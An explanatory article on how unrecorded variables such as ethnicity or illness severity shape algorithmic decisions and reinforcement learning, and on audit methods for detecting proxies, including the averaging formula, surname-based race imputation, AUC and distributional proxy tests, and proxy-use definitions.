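# How unmeasured variables influence learned algorithms and reinforcement learning, and how to detect it

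## How a variable that is not an input can affect a decision

A learned algorithm is a rule that a computer extracts from past cases. An insurer fits one to old claims and uses it to price new policies, and a hospital fits one to old records and uses it to pick patients for extra care. The rule's inputs are a fixed list of facts about each person, but facts missing from that list often affect the result too. A customer's ethnicity, the severity of a patient's illness or a user's gullibility can change a decision even though nobody entered it. These are hidden variables, which affect a system's outputs or their consequences without being among its inputs.

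A variable that is not an input can affect a decision in three ways. First, the inputs may contain enough information for the system to reconstruct the variable wholly or partly (an inferred variable). Second, the variable may have shaped the training data and so biased what the system learned from them (an omitted variable). Third, the variable may be part of the environment the system acts on, and affect the system through how that environment responds. These ways overlap, and ethnicity, for example, can affect a decision in all three at once.

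### Targets, proxies and protected attributes

An algorithm's target variable is the quantity it learns to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates this with a spam filter. People label old messages as spam or not spam, and this label is the target variable. The computer finds which features of a message, such as certain phrases or sender addresses, are associated with the label. People roughly agree on what counts as spam, but a company that wants software to pick out good employees has to decide what "good" means in its data, and that choice can favour some groups over others.

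A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that is statistically associated with a hidden variable. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give the name on a CV as a single input that can reveal gender, and a person's browsing history as a combination that can. (Medical writers also use "proxy" for a target that stands in for something else, such as cost for illness. "Stand-in target" avoids the confusion.)

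A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, cite two such laws in insurance: a 2004 EU directive that forbids insurers to use gender as a rating factor, and Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, which forbids unfair discrimination by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Many hidden variables have no such protection. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, report that Dutch insurers charged extra for car cover when the customer's apartment number contained a letter, as in 4A or 20C. The letter is presumably a proxy for something about the building or its residents, but it is hard to say what, and no statute specifically protects people whose apartment numbers contain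 a letter.

### The averaging formula

Write Y for the target (next year's claims, say), x for the inputs and d for the hidden variable. The best prediction from the inputs alone, in the sense of smallest squared error, is the average of Y among people with those inputs, E[Y | x]. Probability theory then gives, with no assumption about the algorithm:

$$E[Y \mid x] = \sum_d E[Y \mid x, d]\,P(d \mid x)$$

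The formula averages the predictions one would make knowing each possible value of d, weighting each prediction by how common that value is among people with inputs x. A model without access to d still averages over it, and because the weights depend on x, it averages differently for different people. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) call E[Y | x, d] the best-estimate price and E[Y | x] the unawareness price, and interpret the formula as an implicit inference of d. Fitting the model to the data is enough to produce this effect, even if no line of the program computes a guess at anyone's group.

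Suppose claims cost 400 a year on average in group A and 600 in group B, whatever the postcode. The north of the city is 80% B and the south is 20% B. An insurer that has no record of group, and prices on postcode alone, arrives at these prices:

- North: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = 560
- South: 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440

Northerners pay 120 more, but living in the north causes none of that gap. The gap equals the difference in cost between the groups (200) multiplied by the difference in composition between the two areas (60 percentage points). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap.

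A member of A in the north pays 560 for cover that costs the insurer 400, while a member of B in the south pays 440 for cover that costs 600. If the two areas have equal populations, members of B pay 536 on average and members of A pay 464, so pricing on postcode reproduces 72 of the 200 difference in cost between the groups. Each price still matches the average cost of a policy in its area, which is 560 in the north, so an insurer that compares prices with claims area by area finds no discrepancy.

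The formula is an identity that holds for any d, even the customer's shoe size, so it does not by itself show that d distorts the price. If claims do not vary with d once x is fixed, all the terms in the average are equal and the weights make no difference. So d can distort the price of x only if claims vary with d at fixed x and x carries information about d. Both conditions hold in the postcode example. Averaging with the same weights for everybody would give 500 in both areas, which is the idea behind what actuaries call the discrimination-free price.

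Real postcodes usually have some effect of their own. If theft in the north adds 30 to everyone's claims there, the price gap grows to 150, and an analyst with no record of group membership cannot separate the 30 from the 120.

### Why deleting the column fails

Removing the protected attribute from the inputs does not solve the problem, because the remaining inputs carry the same information, which is known as redundant encoding. Computer scientists call this attempted remedy fairness through unawareness, and the insurer in the postcode example has already applied it.

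In a linear model, leaving out a variable shifts part of its effect onto the coefficient of a variable correlated with it. If claims are Y = a + bx + cd plus noise, and the average of d rises by m for each unit of x, then fitting Y to x alone gives x a coefficient of b + cm. In the example, x = 1 for the north, d = 1 for group B, b = 0, c = 200 and m = 0.6, so the postcode gets a coefficient of 120 even though it has no effect of its own.

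Deleting the postcode as well may only shift the problem to other inputs. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that finds a group defined by a particular model of car, a particular postcode and a birth year between 1981 and 1987, 90% of whose members have dark skin. Each of these facts may reveal little alone. A flexible model with hundreds of inputs can pick up combinations that nobody would think to look for, and an auditor who checks the inputs one at a time will miss them. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of parole software that excludes ethnic origin but keeps the number of previous offences. Both that number and a guilty plea can reflect past bias in policing. Deleting every input affected by bias could mean discarding nearly all the data, but the alternative is to keep biased data.

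Erasing d also makes the system harder to audit later, because the averages in the formula require it. An insurer that has erased group from its records can no longer work out how much of its postcode factor reflects group.

### When the variable has already shaped the data

An omitted variable causes harm before training starts, often through the choice of target, and the inputs may not reveal it. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from the centre, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, traffic jams will make people with an immigrant background late more often. The target penalises them for this even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else. A model that predicts the target perfectly will reproduce this penalty.

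The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, outputs and target. Their sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The inputs were insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The algorithm excluded race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

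At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker by measures of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. The gap arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) attribute this difference to unequal access to health care, which makes White people more likely to seek treatment, and so to incur costs, than equally sick members of racial minorities.

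The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked accuracy by race against recorded spending would have passed the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the health gap at the threshold closed. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

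Their experiment with targets isolates the cause better than the simulation does. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% of patients when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found 48,772 excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

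The study does not show whether the algorithm inferred race, and its result does not depend on this. Past costs were among the inputs, and a patient of any race with poor access to care tends to have low costs in both the input year and the predicted year. Unequal access distorted the target, and access was correlated with race.

More recent medical models have the same weakness. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort whose organisers tested everyone's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Of the participants with haemoglobin low enough to count as anaemic, 62% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. For diabetes the figure was 19%. The researchers trained models on identical inputs to find these unrecorded cases. Models trained to predict recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29%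 fewer of them than models trained to predict the blood results. The gaps in the records were selective. At equal severity, doctors were more likely to record anaemia in the most deprived participants and in non-white ones. This may not be the direction readers of the 2019 study expect, so an auditor has to measure which way the records are distorted.

Past human decisions can also serve as a target. In the 1980s, a British medical school had a computer program imitate its selectors' earlier choices, and the program rejected a disproportionate number of women and non-white applicants. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on the official inquiry, report that the programmer wrote in negative weights for being female and for being non-Caucasian. Sex and ethnicity were therefore inputs, so this was direct discrimination, although it is often cited as a case of bias absorbed from training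 data.

How much a skewed target harms a group depends on the proxies available. Ceccon and colleagues took seven datasets, changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data, varied the strength of the proxies, and tested the models on unaltered data. They found that label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm than the group's under-representation in the data, which gets more attention. The averaging formula suggests why. If the training data understate Y by a fixed amount for group B, the prediction at x falls in proportion to P(B | x). The loss is therefore spread over everyone when there are no proxies, and falls almost entirely on members of B when the proxies are strong.

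### When the environment responds

An insurer's model makes predictions that people then act on. In reinforcement learning, the system itself acts and learns from what happens next. The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number that scores how well things are going. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per trajectory.

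OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one, which may omit information. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the agent generally has no access to the environment's state and may do better by constructing its own state from its history. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers often simplify the problem by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state. This assumption rules out hidden variables by definition.

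Suppose an agent chooses between a plain sales message and a pushy one, and is rewarded for each sale. The plain message sells to 30% of customers, whether they are trusting or sceptical. The pushy message sells to 60% of trusting customers and 10% of sceptical ones, but the agent observes nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two groups. If half the customers are trusting, the pushy message sells to 35% of customers overall, so a well-trained policy sends it to everyone. If only 30% are trusting, it sells to 25%, so a well-trained policy sends the plain message instead. The policy switches when the share of trusting customers crosses 40%. That share therefore determines the policy, even though no input reveals it and all the recorded data are accurate.

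An agent with a memory can also use a customer's first response to infer whether that customer is trusting. If half the customers are trusting, 30 of every 35 who buy after a pushy message are trusting, or 86%. An agent that keeps track of such odds has what theorists call a belief state. The agent created this proxy by sending the message, so an audit of the inputs available before then would have found no proxy.

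Systems outside reinforcement learning can have the same kind of loop. In 2013 it emerged that Google searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the advertising system favoured the advertisements people clicked on most and so reproduced the bias in those clicks. For predictive policing, Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a neighbourhood with many immigrants and average crime, where the police pay extra attention. They record more crime there than elsewhere, and a model trained on those records will send them back to the same neighbourhood.

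### Revealed, represented, used

An auditor can establish separately whether a hidden variable is revealed, represented or used. It is revealed if someone can predict it from the inputs, represented if the model's internal state encodes it, and used if it changes the output. Researchers usually check for representation with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the variable from the internal activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that earlier researchers were tempted to assume that recoverable information was also used, without showing that it was. They find the same gap in studies of the brain, where information about the kind of object a person is looking at appears across much of the visual system, but only some of it predicts how the person classifies the object.

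Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which the inputs reveal a variable but the best price does not use it. An insurer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent of each other. The protected attribute d has a correlation of 0.1 with x₁ and 0.9 with x₂, so the two inputs together explain 82% of its variance. An auditor who checked only whether the inputs reveal d would find that they do. But expected claims equal x₁, and x₂ affects only how widely claims scatter around that average. The best price is therefore x₁, and adding d to the inputs would not change it for any customer.

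In this example, prices still correlate weakly with d because x₁ does, and Lindholm and colleagues prove that this price fails all three of the most popular statistical criteria of fairness between groups. A difference in outputs between groups therefore does not prove that the pricing uses d either.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that image models trained to count objects can represent a variable without using it. These models process a picture through many layers as a set of "tokens", one for each patch of the image. In the last layer, a probe reads the count from the objects' tokens with high accuracy, yet replacing those tokens no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens flips the answer, although a probe recovers little about the count. A probe's failure to find a variable is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use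 it.

The three findings constrain one another somewhat. A model computes its internal state from its inputs, so it cannot represent what the inputs do not reveal, provided that an agent's whole history counts as input. It is harder to establish that a variable is "used", because nobody can directly change a variable that is not an input. In the postcode example, a customer who changed group but stayed in the north would still pay 560. The price depends on the postcode, which got its weight from the difference between the groups. The formal definition of proxy use deals with this by requiring an intermediate computation that is associated with the hidden variable and affects the output.

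Whether a system uses a hidden variable is a separate question from whether that use is wrong. Lawyers need a neutral word for treating people differently, so Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use "differentiation" and keep "discrimination" mostly for the objectionable kind. Inferring hidden variables is often harmless, and is sometimes the purpose of the system. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses the running example of a robot that receives camera images and an instruction to pick up a red mug. The mug's height is not an input, so the robot has to infer it to grasp the mug.

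Undiagnosed illness is a more valuable example. Jeong and colleagues built models to estimate, from other records, who would have an abnormal blood result at enrolment. The models never received that result as an input. With the best model, finding each case of anaemia took 11 tests, compared with 33 when testing people at random.

Even so, it can be hard to judge whether the effect is good or bad. When a diabetes model was trained on blood results instead of recorded diagnoses, the share of undiagnosed non-white participants it selected for testing rose from 26% to 74%. The share of cases it found in this group rose from 32% to 89%, but only about 3% of those selected had a diabetes-range result. This could be seen as good screening, since such results were nearly four times as common in this group as among white participants, or as a burden of mostly negative tests that falls unequally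 by ethnicity. Part of the difference in results may also come from the blood test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar level.

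## Testing whether the inputs reveal the variable

To test whether a system's inputs reveal a hidden variable, an auditor needs records of both for the same people. Often nobody recorded the variable, sometimes because of the law. In the United States, a lender generally may not ask about race or ethnicity when someone applies for a car loan, but must ask when someone applies for a mortgage (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). A regulator who suspects a car lender of discrimination therefore starts without data on applicants' race or ethnicity.

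### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest remedy is to ask people. Researchers usually treat self-reports as the standard for judging other methods, but some people decline to answer and others answer late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined late reporting of race in health data. Estimates of racial gaps were wrong when made before the reports were complete, and the size and direction of the error varied with the health outcome, the area and the pair of groups compared.

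An auditor can also link the system's records to a list that already includes the variable. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to car insurance premiums for each ZIP code. This method works only if someone else has already collected the variable, and it leaves out everyone missing from that list.

Failing both, the auditor can impute the variable, which means estimating it from something else. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). As *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) sets it out, the starting point is the racial composition of the person's neighbourhood in the census, and the surname then serves as evidence that shifts those odds. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group d is

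$$P(d \mid s, g) = \frac{P(d \mid g)\,P(s \mid d)}{\sum_{d'} P(d' \mid g)\,P(s \mid d')}$$

Take the city from the pricing example, where group B makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 members of B have a certain surname, compared with 1 in every 1,000 members of A. For a person with that surname, the probability of belonging to B is:

- North: (0.8 × 0.003) / (0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0.001) = 92%
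- South: (0.2 × 0.003) / (0.2 × 0.003 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 43%

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among members of one group. The assumption is not quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its 2013 action against Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether imputed race could support a case with such large consequences. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) had even less information, only ZIP-level data, when they examined 34 car insurers in Illinois. They call the result an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit.

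### How wrong labels distort a gap

Errors in the labels can bias the measured gaps between groups, shrinking one gap and inflating another. Suppose an auditor of the postcode-only insurer knows only people's addresses, and so labels everyone in the north B and everyone in the south A. One label in five is wrong. People labelled B claim 560 a year on average and people labelled A claim 440, so the gap in claims appears to be 120 when it is really 200. The gap in prices also appears to be 120, when it is really 72.

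Claims in this example depend on group, not postcode, so each mislabelled person pulls the average of the group they are wrongly placed in towards that of the other group. The two error rates of 20% add up, so the gap in claims shrinks by 40%. Because prices depend on postcode rather than group, labels built from postcodes match the pricing rule perfectly, which true group membership does not.

*ℓBISG* (2026) proves a general version of the shrinkage. The proof assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. If the auditor assigns each person to their most likely group, the error in the measured gap is proportional to the total misclassification rate and has the opposite sign to the true gap. In the paper's test, keeping the probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group cut the average error in estimated racial composition from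 2.3 percentage points to 1.0.

In many audits, the auditor regresses the price on race and legitimate factors, then reads off the coefficient for each group. Xin and colleagues show that with imputed race, each coefficient becomes a weighted mixture of the true effects for several groups. This pulls the estimates towards the majority group even when most labels are right. In their North Carolina data, the labelling errors also varied with the racial composition and prosperity of the ZIP code, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Among the earlier studies they review, two on mortgages found that BISG overstated racial gaps, while later work on loans also found understatement. Estimates can also depend heavily on how sure the auditor has to be before assigning a label.

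Surnames bring an error of their own, which *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) analyses. A woman who takes her husband's surname has a name that carries information about his race. If they belong to different groups, the imputation tends to misplace her, and it seldom makes this mistake about him. The resulting bias is the product of three quantities. If 10% of the women in a group have such surnames, the imputation is 60 percentage points less likely to place these women in their own group, and their average claims differ by 100 from those of the group's other women, the estimate moves by 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. (This leaves aside women from other groups whom the imputation wrongly adds.)

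One statistical correction for imputed labels, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a race, a location and the other recorded characteristics. According to the married-surname analysis, the bias it describes should survive this correction, because the women concerned may differ from others of their race. Kallus and colleagues, whose 2022 work Xin and colleagues summarise, showed that proxies alone generally cannot determine the size of a gap, so they calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. A wide range is inconvenient for a regulator, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a precise number that depends on the surname assumption.

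### The European rule on sensitive data

In Europe, an auditor who can obtain real labels must check whether the law permits their use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The article concerns "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Previously, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to providers of other systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

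This permission is exceptional and applies only when the processing is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. The organisation must limit re-use, pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties or give them access to it, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

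Read literally, the ban on access by other parties makes it hard to give the labels to an outside auditor. Because of the deletion rule, an organisation may also have to collect the labels again for its next audit. Article 4a permits testing with these labels but states that it creates no duty to test. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, though the same package of amendments postponed the rules for those systems.

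### Predicting the variable from the inputs

Once the labels exist, the auditor trains a new classifier to predict the hidden variable from the inputs of the system under audit, without using the system's outputs. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies this way and evaluate the classifier by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

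In the postcode example, the member of B lives in the north and the member of A in the south in 64% of such pairs. In another 32%, both live in the same area, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

The auditor has to score the classifier on people outside its training set, which a flexible model can memorise. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows what score chance alone produces. The classifier should be at least as flexible as the system under audit and receive the same inputs in the same form. A low score from a weak classifier, or from a few hundred records, is little evidence that a larger model could not extract the variable.

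Plain accuracy is a poor score when the group is small. If 3% of customers belong to it, a program that answers "no" for everybody is right 97% of the time. AUC avoids this problem, because the same program would score 0.5, but a good AUC can still exaggerate how much the inputs reveal about any one person. Suppose a classifier picks out 80% of the members and wrongly picks out 10% of everyone else. The share of members among the people it selects is nearly seven times the base rate, which is plenty to shift an average price, but it is still only about 20%, so most of the people selected are not members.

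### Small pockets and rare groups

AUC and correlation are averages over the whole population, so a feature can score badly on both and still identify a few people almost with certainty. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this case. Sharma works at Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

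The distributional proxy test checks one input at a time. It divides the input's values into regions, such as ten income bands or a list of countries, and calculates the share of group members in each region. If the highest share reaches a threshold T, the test flags the input as a proxy.

A single threshold for all groups would be unfair to small ones. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence instead, using the Bayes factor B, which is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. Bayes' rule states that the odds of membership inside the region equal B times the odds in the population. If the group's overall share is π, the odds inside the region are Bπ/(1 − π), and turning odds back into a share gives

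$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and about 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. A fixed cut-off of 0.95 would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3% group, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%. Inputs that reveal membership in a small minority would therefore nearly always pass.

To compare the test with averages, Sharma generated 10,000 artificial records with a group share of 20%, for which T is 0.826. In the first feature, the share of members rose smoothly with the value. The second had a cluster of members in the middle of its range, covering one tenth of the records. The third had a revealing value that only 1% of people had. All three associations had the same nominal strength, B = 19.

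| Feature | Highest share in any region | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Correlation misses the pocket because members inside it have middling values, so the group's average barely differs from everyone else's. The AUC figure for the pocket makes the new test look somewhat better than it should, because Sharma ranked people by the feature's raw value. A classifier trained on that feature would learn to rank the pocket first and, given the stated set-up, would reach about 0.70. The rare value is stronger evidence for the new test. It covers only about 4% of the group's members, so no classifier using that feature could score much above 0.5, however certain the inference about those few. The averages in the table also fall slightly below 0.826, so the test can miss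 an input exactly at the threshold.

Real data show the same pattern. In Adult, a widely used dataset of American census records, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male, "wife" as a proxy for female and several countries of birth as proxies for race. Of the 106 people born in Jamaica, 92.5% were Black, compared with 9.6% of the whole dataset, yet birth in Jamaica had an AUC of 0.50 for predicting whether someone was Black. Mutual information, another average measure, ranked birth in the United States as more informative about being Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in the Philippines, China or Vietnam, because it counts evidence against membership as well as evidence for it, and many people in the dataset were born in the United States.

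Taking the highest share over many regions can cause false alarms, since a region with three people in it can consist entirely of one group by chance. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval, and left out two countries with fewer than 30 records each. Imputed labels cause the opposite error. If the imputation gives members a probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1, a region that is 95% members will appear to be 86% members, so the auditor has to lower the threshold accordingly. This correction assumes that the imputation is equally accurate across the values of the input, so it fails when the auditor tests postcodes with BISG labels, which are partly based on the postcode.

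The choice of B matters more than any of these refinements, and no regulator has fixed it. Sharma suggests comparing an input with ones that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which also differ between groups. In one example Sharma set B at 3, and low educational attainment just qualified as a proxy for membership of a small racial category. It would have fallen far short at 19. The postcode in the pricing example has a Bayes factor of only 4, so it would not count as a proxy at 19 either, although it adds 120 to the price for people living in the north. Under the averaging formula, an input can affect prices if the mix of groups differs across its values, even if it doesn't make anyone's group nearly certain. A lender that runs this test with a high B can therefore find the inputs that almost identify a group and still miss the ones that affect its prices most.

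### Combinations of inputs

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss information that only a combination of inputs reveals, as Sharma acknowledges. Suppose applicants answer two yes-or-no questions, half of them say yes to each, and the two answers are unrelated. Group B consists of the applicants who said yes exactly once (an exclusive or). Half of those who said yes to the first question belong to B, the same share as in the whole population, and the same is true for the second question. Each answer therefore has zero correlation with group and a Bayes factor of 1, but the two answers together identify every member. A linear classifier would also fail, because any weighted sum of the two answers has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

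In real data, an input may reveal a protected attribute only in some contexts. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define a proxy as an input that determines the protected attribute in some context that does not determine it alone. In a German credit dataset, they found no single women borrowing to buy a car, so among people borrowing for a car, being single reveals that the applicant is a man. Their method searches for rules of this kind and checks whether the reasons for a decision apply only to one group. However, a rule learned from one dataset may reflect only who is in it and fail for other applicants, such as single women who do borrow to buy cars.

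An auditor therefore needs the classifier that uses all the inputs together, and can check its results for pockets. Sorting held-out people by the classifier's score and checking the share of members in the top 1% will expose a small group whose membership the inputs jointly reveal, even if the overall AUC is unremarkable.

### Race in medical images, traits in text

Single-feature tests don't work on images and text, because one pixel or one word reveals almost nothing. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) ran the joint test on medical scans. They trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists had not thought such scans showed. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

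The obvious explanations did not account for the models' ability to predict race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease distribution and breast density each reached 0.61. The models could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that a human expert could not tell they were X-rays.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later showed with two large datasets that the settings for taking and processing an x-ray affect what these models predict. This partly reflected differences in how the original hospitals had imaged different groups. A model can therefore pick up race from how a hospital images its patients, without any anatomical difference, and a doctor looking for a visible sign of race in the scan would miss that signal. Lotter did not claim that the settings fully explain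 the models' predictions.

For text, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer traits such as age, sex, income and place of residence from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the right answer on its first guess in 85% of cases and within three guesses in 95%. The clues could be slight. For example, a writer who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers know that manoeuvre well. Human readers supplied the reference answers, so these figures measure agreement with careful readers, who could be wrong. The figures also average over traits with very different base rates. A blind guess is right about half the time for sex but almost never for city. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what current models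 can infer.

The X-ray researchers supplied thousands of labelled examples, but GPT-4 needed no training specific to this task because a general language model has already learned the associations. Sharma cites an argument by Anthis and colleagues (2025) that fairness through unawareness is unattainable for such models, partly because they can infer group membership from what people write. Dialect alone may be enough for them to do so. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical cases, and Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this bias grew when the model compared texts in different dialects side by side. Sharma proposes screening incoming text with a classifier that estimates group membership, and rewriting the text where necessary, but nobody has shown that such rewriting reliably preserves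 the meaning.

### What a positive result leaves unproved

Almost any rich set of inputs will reveal something about age, sex or ethnicity, so an auditor should expect a positive result. This result does not establish that the system represents the variable, which probes can test, or that it uses the variable. The auditor's classifier learned from labels that the system never had. A system trained to predict claims should learn group membership only to the extent that it helps predict claims, and in the two-input example of Lindholm and colleagues it did not help at all.

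The test does not show whether information about the variable helps, because it does not use claims or prices. In the postcode example, the AUC is 0.80 whether or not the two groups differ in cost.

A positive result also doesn't show that an input has no legitimate use. Under a definition that Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, an input is a proxy only if its association with the outcome is due entirely to group membership. The postcode fits that definition if living in the north has no effect of its own. If theft adds 30 to every northern claim, the postcode no longer fits, although it reveals as much about group as before and still carries the 120. Sharma objects that the definition makes an input's status depend on what the lender is predicting, and prefers a test of the input alone. That test is simple to run, but the auditor still has to find out by other means whether the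 decisions depend on what the inputs reveal.

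## Testing whether the decisions depend on the variable

When a customer's group is not an input, an auditor cannot test whether decisions depend on it by changing the group and observing the price. The auditor therefore needs a definition of "use" that also covers variables a system can only infer.

### Proxy use

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) build such a definition from the case of Target, an American retailer that drew criticism in 2012 for predicting pregnancy from customers' shopping and marketing baby products to them. They compare four imaginary retailers:

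- Explicit use: the retailer takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription records and advertises baby products accordingly.
- Inferred use: the retailer advertises to customers who bought two products associated with pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion.
- No use: the retailer picks customers who bought one product associated with pregnancy and one associated with not being pregnant, such as vitamins and camping gear. The resulting selection is unrelated to pregnancy.
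- Masked use: the retailer infers pregnancy from purchases, but also sends baby advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and seldom look at advertisements.

Masking can hide the inference completely. Suppose half of all customers look at advertisements, whether pregnant or not. If the retailer sends baby advertisements to pregnant customers who look and to non-pregnant customers who don't, half of each group receives them. An auditor who compared the two groups would find equal advertising rates, as they would if the retailer had ignored pregnancy.

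Under the definition, a program has proxy use of a variable if it contains an intermediate computation that meets two conditions. The result of the computation is strongly associated with the variable, and changing that result can change the program's output. The masking retailer's check for vitamins and lotion meets both. The combined check for vitamins and camping gear fails the first. (Buying vitamins is still associated with pregnancy by itself, so the "no use" verdict depends on how strong an association has to be.)

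Two numbers make the definition precise. Write u for the result of the intermediate computation and d for the hidden variable. The strength of the association is

$$1 - \frac{H(u \mid d) + H(d \mid u)}{H(u, d)}$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives 1 if u and d determine each other and 0 if they are independent. It counts prediction in both directions for a practical reason. A rich set of inputs, taken together, predicts almost any attribute, so a one-way measure would find that nearly every model uses nearly everything.

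The second number, influence, is the probability that the program's output changes when it runs on one randomly chosen person's inputs but uses another randomly chosen person's value of u. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate computation in it has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

For the insurer that prices on postcode alone, the association between postcode and group is 0.16. The influence is 0.5, because half the time the second person lives in the other half of the city. An auditor who set ε at 0.2 would find no proxy use, although the postcode changes the price by 120. Datta and colleagues let whoever applies the definition choose both thresholds.

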